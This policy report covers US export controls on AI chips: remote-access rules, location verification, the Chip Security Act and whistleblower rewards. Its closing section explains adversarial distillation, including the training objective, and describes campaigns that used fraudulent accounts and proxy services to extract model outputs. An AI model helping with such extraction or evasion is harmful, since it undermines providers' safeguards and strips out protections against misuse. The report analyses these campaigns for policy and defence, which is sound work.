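When export rules depend on what a supplier knows, the supplier can benefit from not asking questions. BIS has tried to prevent this by requiring suppliers to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier must resolve the doubt before it goes ahead.

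The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this duty in writing.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to companies from restricted countries must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, if they want to continue. The rule does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Applying by the deadline is not enough, and operators that continue without a licence face future export restrictions. BIS will review each application individually, so the rule does not ban all large rentals.

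### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", a program that ranks or suggests products or content, like those used by online shops and social media companies. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must still report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it has made.

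The exception could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems as well as training language models. It is hard to police, because the same chips can do both jobs and a supplier seldom sees what they are running. Katten notes that the rule's introduction says operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, whereas the binding text exempts them. It therefore advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

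### The licence for five countries

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. It does so because it considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS can add other countries.

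Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence. Instead, their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the product, the quantity and the destination. The exemption matters because, according to Tan, the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those companies still need a licence under the data-centre rule if they rent enough of the chips to Chinese customers.

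The five-country rule lets BIS see sales that previously did not need its approval. A local firm like the one in the Super Micro indictment would have to apply before receiving servers, and BIS could ask why it needed so many. The rule also puts pressure on host governments. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may use import restrictions or Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

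### What the rule leaves open

A Chinese customer can still rent up to 760 H100s without triggering the data-centre rule. That is far too few to train a leading model. Tan judges that INF Tech's chips, about seven times the limit, were enough to fine-tune such a model (adapt it with some further training) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But this part of the rule does little to stop military research institutes, which generally need fewer chips.

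It is also unclear whether BIS will add together the computing power rented by several small customers. WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that it will. Katten advises operators to track the computing power of each customer group. The counting method could determine whether a data centre with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, needs a licence.

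A larger weakness is that BIS counts chips by data centre, not by customer. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,000, while each provider stayed below the limit. Splitting chips this way is less useful for training the largest models, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which is slow and difficult across separate providers. BIS might also consider the sites linked if the customer made them work as one, though no single provider would see the whole arrangement. Splitting is a more serious problem for running finished models and testing many small ones, because that work is much easier to divide.

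Hidden ownership threatens the rule at any scale. Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can conceal who owns a customer and that virtual private networks can disguise where its users are. A supplier relies on the data centre's checks, which in turn rely on documents from the customer. Similar assurances from Hsu misled Lenovo in the Operation Gatekeeper case. BIS would struggle to check these documents itself. Reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS is already overstretched by its work on hardware exports.

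The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to an American cloud company for use in Virginia, it exports nothing, so BIS cannot attach a condition to the sale. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent some chips in the United States but prefer other countries, where American agencies have less power to watch them. The new rule makes foreign rentals harder, which weakens that preference.

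The House Select Committee on the CCP proposed limits on American cloud providers at home and conditions on chips sent abroad. BIS has imposed only the conditions on chips. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would address American providers, but weakly. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

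### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, but does not mention remote access. BIS had supported a bill to add it, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the House debate of January 2026 that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, 2026). A company challenging the November rule could cite both BIS's support for the bill and Lawler's statement to argue that the agency lacks authority over remote access.

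BIS answers that the rule logically extends existing controls. Its case is strong for new shipments. BIS has long had end-use controls, and Tan wrote before the rule appeared that the agency could already restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports.

The argument is weaker for chips that were already abroad. If a Malaysian operator legally imported servers in 2025 and accepts a new customer in 2027, no goods change hands, yet BIS calls this an in-country transfer. The 90-day requirement is even harder to defend, since the operator may change nothing. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition these licences would lift. A successful challenge might therefore leave the controls on future shipments in place but exempt many of the chips that Chinese companies rent today.

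For some existing deals, BIS can also argue that the 2023 rule already covered a data centre's majority user. That reading could apply to very large deals with a single customer, but it conflicts with many companies' understanding of the law, and BIS published it only after those companies had signed long contracts.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, would settle most of this dispute. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, license and punish. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. This definition does not depend on an export, so Tan expects the bill to cover data centres in the United States as well as those abroad. The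 bill would allow BIS to write rules on remote access but would not require it to.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. Neither had become law by early December 2026. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it also stalled in the Senate. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), and any bill still pending then would have to be reintroduced.

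Part of the idea may survive in the annual defence bill through the AI OVERWATCH Act. Eastland reports that the act includes provisions backed by McCormick to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### Whether to allow renting

One argument for leaving rentals legal is that a provider can disconnect a tenant within minutes, whereas a chip sold to China can't be taken back. Tan describes restrictions on rentals as a measure that Washington can use only once, so it might do better to save them until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. However, cutting off tenants would only stop further training on the rented chips. Tenants would keep any models they had already trained, and the longer the United States waits, the more models they will have.

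Rentals also give American intelligence agencies a chance to monitor what customers run. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor this themselves, but they are technically able to, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is strongest for American companies and data centres on American soil. It is weaker for Tencent's contract with a Japanese provider, and weaker still for a small local operator.

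A ban might also lead Chinese companies to smuggle the chips they can no longer rent. Smuggled chips would be worse for the United States than rented ones, since nobody could switch them off or observe their use. But smugglers could probably replace only part of the lost capacity. ByteDance's reported deployment alone equals about an eighth of the total that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China in two years, and the new licence requirement covers several of the countries that smugglers shipped through.

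Retaliation is a more immediate risk. China answered the Affiliates Rule in 2025 with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and Tan notes that the country still makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defence manufacturers need. VOA reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule a breach of understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response.

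Southeast Asian governments would lose business as well, and data centres there might turn to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. A large-scale switch is unlikely soon, because Chinese suppliers have too few chips even for their own market. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia, which has the most to lose if customers leave, has promised to apply the new rule worldwide.

Supporters of restrictions reply that it makes no sense to forbid a sale but let the same customer rent the same chip. The reported deals support this argument, since Chinese companies used rented chips to train their most advanced models, which is the work export controls were supposed to slow. Easy rentals also weaken the United States in negotiations. If Tencent can rent better chips from a Japanese provider, it has less reason to want a licence for H200s, and Beijing has less reason to make concessions for one.

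Tan doubted the size of the problem mainly because individual customers rent too little to train a leading model. That is true of INF Tech, but not of ByteDance, whose 36,000 B200s are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. The case for controlling deals as large as ByteDance's is strong, but it is weaker near the November threshold, where BIS's already overworked staff will have to examine many ordinary customers. Tan suggested that BIS examine only clusters large enough to train leading models, which are far above that threshold. Raising it would free staff to investigate the few customers that matter most, though it would also let military institutes rent more without a licence.

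Tang and Tran describe the change as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. That requires ongoing supervision of foreign data centres, with which BIS has little experience.

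## Inspections, penalties and location checks on chips

The November 2026 rule lets BIS decide where more chips may go, but the agency still has few ways to find out whether they stay there. It may see the paperwork for the first export and nothing afterwards, even if the buyer resells the chips or ships them elsewhere under a false description.

CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports a controlled AI chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. The November rule partly does this by requiring monthly reports, but only on shipments to American-owned companies in five countries.

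### How diversion comes to light

Many leads come from people close to the trade. An informant exposed the last shipments in the Operation Gatekeeper case, and Super Micro's compliance staff questioned Company-1's orders before prosecutors brought charges.

American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in server shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), citing a Reuters investigation. A tracker can record a shipment's whole route and give prosecutors evidence. But officials have to suspect the shipment before it leaves, so trackers are of little use against a buyer whose paperwork looks normal.

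Outsiders occasionally find chips by accident. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding 32 Nvidia B300s at internet addresses registered in China, through monitoring software that operators had left open to the public. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the wider sample included 4,724 Nvidia processors at Chinese addresses, 374 of them from the Blackwell generation. Lava warned that this did not prove a violation, because traffic can pass through a Chinese address while the chip is somewhere else. Nvidia replied that recent court cases had involved diversion of "less than one half of one percent", a figure that excludes any diversion investigators have missed. Epoch AI tried to account for undetected smuggling as well, and estimated the total at about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

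### End-use checks

BIS's main tool for finding out what happened to a particular export is the end-use check. An officer visits the buyer either before BIS decides on a licence, to check whether the company exists and has a plausible use for what it ordered, or after the goods arrive, to see them and compare their serial numbers with the export papers. If the officer cannot confirm the buyer's account, BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List, which obliges sellers to take extra precautions, or on the Entity List, which is much more damaging.

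These visits usually need the host government's cooperation, and the buyer often knows the date in advance. The inspectors in the Super Micro case allegedly saw relabelled dummy servers, so checking serial numbers on stickers proves little.

BIS can make few such visits. Congress gave the agency about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Company-1 alone bought more than ten times that amount in servers. The agency's staff of several hundred also has to license and police exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the agency's extremely constrained resources have made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

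### What sellers' staff must catch

BIS has so few officers that it relies on manufacturers and distributors to turn away bad customers, and they are often better placed than BIS to do it. Nvidia, for example, stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed the company.

But a seller that investigates its customers thoroughly may lose sales to one that doesn't. CNAS recommended that chip companies use their technical abilities to vet buyers much more carefully, require their distributors to do the same and report their efforts to BIS. Nvidia has begun to reorganise along these lines. On 30 November 2026 it announced plans for a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and a security team that will assess the risks posed by customers. It had not yet filled the compliance post, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for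 Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Reporting to the board should make it harder for managers to overrule compliance staff, as they allegedly did at Super Micro.

### Penalties and profits

A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, without a criminal trial.

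A rough calculation shows when a fine of that size would make smuggling unprofitable:

break-even chance of punishment = profit ÷ fine

Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, a gross profit of 50% to 100% of what the smuggler paid. If the fine is twice the purchase price, the smuggler loses money on average only when the chance of paying it is above 25% at the lower markup, or 50% at the higher one. Epoch AI's central guess is that journalists and investigators together detect about a quarter of smuggling, and detection often doesn't lead to a fine. Freight and middlemen reduce the profit, and the risk of prison adds to the penalty, so the real threshold is probably lower. But many smugglers live outside the United States and work through shell companies with nothing to seize, so their expected fine is close to zero.

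Large companies can pay, so fines should deter them more. Cadence's settlement of more than $140 million is one of the few large penalties so far. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a discussion with two former National Security Council officials, argues that violators have faced almost no consequences and that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment". The French bank paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions, and other banks then spent heavily on compliance. A penalty on that scale would probably change how server makers and distributors treat doubtful orders, but it would do less to deter a broker in Shenzhen.

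### Locating a chip by network delay

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the message over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, according to the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. If a reply arrives over fibre within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. The distance is divided by two because the signal travels to the chip and back.

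Suppose the owner has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in China, because the nearest part of China, the island province of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply from Hainan would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre, and about 13 even over a link that ran at the full speed of light in a vacuum.

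A slow reply reveals much less about where the chip is. If it takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, which includes part of southern China, but it could also be in Singapore behind a congested network. Cables seldom run straight and every router adds delay, so the landmark servers have to be close to the chips. Using several servers also narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

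The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a deliberate delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which makes the owner look more suspicious. The main advantage over satellite navigation is that the location is harder to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that developed the idea, accepts that measuring network delay is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. GPS signals are also weak inside a data centre.

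The check is less useful the closer a chip is to China's border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. Ordinary network delays could easily take that long. C4ADS traced shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, among other countries.

### Proving which chip answered

Timing a reply helps locate a chip only if that chip sent the reply. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The chip therefore has to prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a briefing with the same title as the IAPS paper, describes a system of signed certificates. The server sends an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.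 Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that if a location check relies on a key stored in the chip, someone who physically holds the chip may be able to extract the key and use another machine to impersonate the chip. They propose identifying each processor by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised processors it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

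Older chips have weaker protection or none. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tracking software runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but supports cryptographic proof of identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Epoch AI assumes that most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s and H200s.

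A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. It will still train models offline, and the landmark server will record only that it has stopped responding. That is useful information, but a chip also stops responding when it is broken or stored in a warehouse. Someone has to know which chips should be responding and go to look for those that are not.

### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough public study of these methods. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. The study assesses each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

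Checks by network delay (which CSET calls "ping-based location verification") and physical inspections ranked highest, ahead of other electronic methods of locating a chip, as well as inventory software, video inspections and "mail-in" inspections. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly concludes that on-site inspections are effective but expensive, and that a dishonest operator can more easily stage a video inspection.

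According to Voltgrid News, CSET says network checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays along the route matter. The briefing with the same title as the IAPS paper gives a median error of under 100 km. Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour.

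CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Among earlier estimates, the 2024 IAPS paper put it at under $1 million, and Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is very little compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the roughly $22,500 per chip that Hsu paid in the Gatekeeper case, those chips would have cost about $10 billion. But landmark servers are only part of the expense, because chipmakers would also have to build and maintain the software, and BIS would need staff to follow up the results.

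CSET's companion cost-benefit analysis concludes that network checks are more cost-effective than inspections, and that the best system would combine network checks with a small number of inspections. Network checks become cheaper per chip as the number of chips grows, whereas inspectors have to travel to every new site.

Even a few visits could reveal a lot if inspectors chose which chips to check at random. Suppose a tenth of a site's chips are missing and the inspector picks 30 serial numbers from the sales records. The chance that at least one of those chips is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. To detect dummies relabelled as the missing chips, the inspector would also have to switch on each server and have the chip sign a message with its key.

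CSET wants one body to keep track of where each chip should be and report when it is elsewhere. If each owner had to monitor its own chips, knowledge of their intended location could be lost when a new owner takes over. The body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, because a chipmaker that ran them would be reporting on its own customers. It also says regulators should let companies try different methods at first, and BIS could then decide whether to require a particular one.

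CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that they have significant shortcomings the debate has neglected. The checks would be less useful to an agency without enough staff to investigate the leads. They could still help BIS decide which of thousands of sites its few officers should visit.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia already has much of the technology for location checks. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said that a new software service could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program that reads data about their chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service.

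Using Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require the software of all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Neoclouds will be able to use it to prove to BIS auditors what chips they have and where. The software is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

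The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply or which chips the requirement covers, and it has disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement also applies only to companies that run chips for customers, and a front company that buys servers to forward them has no reason to call itself a neocloud. Nvidia also runs the cloud service itself, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

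### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring such checks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the act would cover chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090.

The act would require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines the term to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could satisfy the law without requiring a network check.

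Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that its author describes as not deeply researched, compares two versions of the bill and finds that the committee also relaxed the deadlines:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
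| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms on chips | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. The Commerce Department could move faster, since these are the latest dates the bill allows. The bill would let the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. Without such a record, officials would find it hard to notice that a chip had stopped responding to location checks.

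By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Eastland describes a requirement to either track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, and reports that the three chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congress had not yet published or passed the final bill, so the deadlines could still differ from those in the March version.

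The act would apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad. An operator that keeps the chips it already has would not have to add location checks, and the act would not cover chips sold inside the United States. A smuggler who claimed to be buying for an American user, as Hsu did, could still receive chips whose location nobody was checking.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing,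 and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

Nvidia has now ordered foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence, software of the kind its trade association doubted was possible, which makes the private conversation less important. The association's objection is stronger if it was about whether such software could be secure against a determined opponent. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't, and no public test has shown how hard that would be. CSIS complained that the 2025 draft did not address forged signals. The March 2026 text at least requires companies to report evidence of attempts to forge them.

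Tech Policy Press's *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it. BIS therefore needs separate rules for rented chips. Location checks would still be worth having even if they detected only smuggling, given how many chips smugglers have moved.

Foreign customers may fear that tracking gives Washington a back door into their computers. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about this, and Nvidia denies it. CSIS asks whether buyers elsewhere would still trust American chips. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device meant to let American law enforcement read private messages.

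This argument is convincing for the basic check, because a server that times a signed reply gets no information about what the chip is computing and cannot switch it off. Customers have more reason to worry about the software around the check, which sends data from their servers to an American company, and about what Congress might require next. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. That would be much closer to the remote off-switch that foreign buyers fear.

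Rehman's main complaint is that the bill is too weak. It calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for by moving incriminating equipment or borrowing what is missing. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by making some visits at short notice or at random. The bill's wording does not stop the Commerce Department from doing the same, so the department could fix this weakness through regulation without waiting for Congress.

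### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, sponsored by Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, would pay people to report smuggling. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House.

Under the bill, an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days from enactment to set up a secure website for reports. It would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting a violation. Federal employees could not claim awards for work that was part of their duties. The bill also excludes people linked to terrorism or on sanctions lists.

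If BIS collected the maximum civil penalty on a $100 million transaction, which is twice the transaction's value, the informant would receive $20 million to $60 million. Few warehouse workers, bookkeepers or compliance staff could earn that much by keeping quiet. Rounds' office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

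Awards depend on fines that BIS collects, so the incentive is strongest for employees of companies with assets in the United States. Someone who exposed a Hong Kong shell company might receive nothing. Still, the bill would cover the people who have most often seen the evidence first, including compliance officers whose managers overrule them. Fines would pay for the awards, so the bill would cost the government little, but BIS would need enough investigators to meet the 60-day deadline.

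## Copying a model by training on its answers

Export controls limit the chips a Chinese company can use to train a model. The company can reduce the computing power it needs by asking an American model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. BIS has no rule aimed at a chatbot's answers, so American developers rely mainly on their terms of service and their own defences.

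### From answers to training data

Distillation trains a weaker model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger one, the "teacher". It is an ordinary technique, and legal when a company uses it on its own models. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gives the example of Gemini Flash in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google distils it from larger Gemini models to offer a faster and cheaper service. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and companies rarely object unless the result competes with them.

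A company that wants to copy a skill such as programming writes a large number of prompts about it, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

loss = −Σ log(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with only 0.1 at 90%. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, including on questions it has not seen. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Outsiders usually get only the text, so they have to collect more of it.

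The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, so reliable grading is valuable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, in this way.

Written-out reasoning is especially useful. If the teacher answers a maths problem with only a number, the student has just a few tokens to learn from. A full solution has hundreds that show how each step leads to the next. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference by training a small model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on different material. GSM8K is a test of school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

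| Training material | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training the student on the model's reasoning instead of its bare answers raised the student's GSM8K score about fifteenfold, but its MATH score by only one to five percentage points. The student started near zero on GSM8K, so much of that gain may have come from learning to work in steps at all, which other worked solutions could also have taught it. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

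Distillation does not give the copying company the teacher's weights, which it would have to steal separately. It also does not copy many of the teacher's safeguards, such as the separate programs that screen requests for help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on harmless programming answers may learn skills that also work for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distillation helped a student towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects.

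### What American companies have reported

In autumn 2024, Microsoft security researchers noticed that a group they believed was connected to DeepSeek was taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Sherry reports in *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work* that OpenAI later said it had found evidence of distillation but declined to describe it.

OpenAI gave more detail in a letter to the House Select Committee on the CCP on 12 February 2026. According to The News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and had linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that OpenAI saw Chinese developers combining copied reasoning with other synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferred answers. The same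 day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, but Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published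 product plans.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September, it attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
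|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. In one of them, a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military unknowingly sent surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu to an American company.

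The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, classes Anthropic's figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* also warns that the figures cover different periods. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their own models, so the practice is probably not rare. The counts are less useful for judging what the Chinese companies gained, because an exchange can be one line or a long programming session. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

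### The September 2026 advisory

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI endorsed the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reach the models through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxy services that gets around regional restrictions and makes requests harder to trace.

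The agencies go further than the American developers by calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of answers a company collected does not show how much those answers improved its models.

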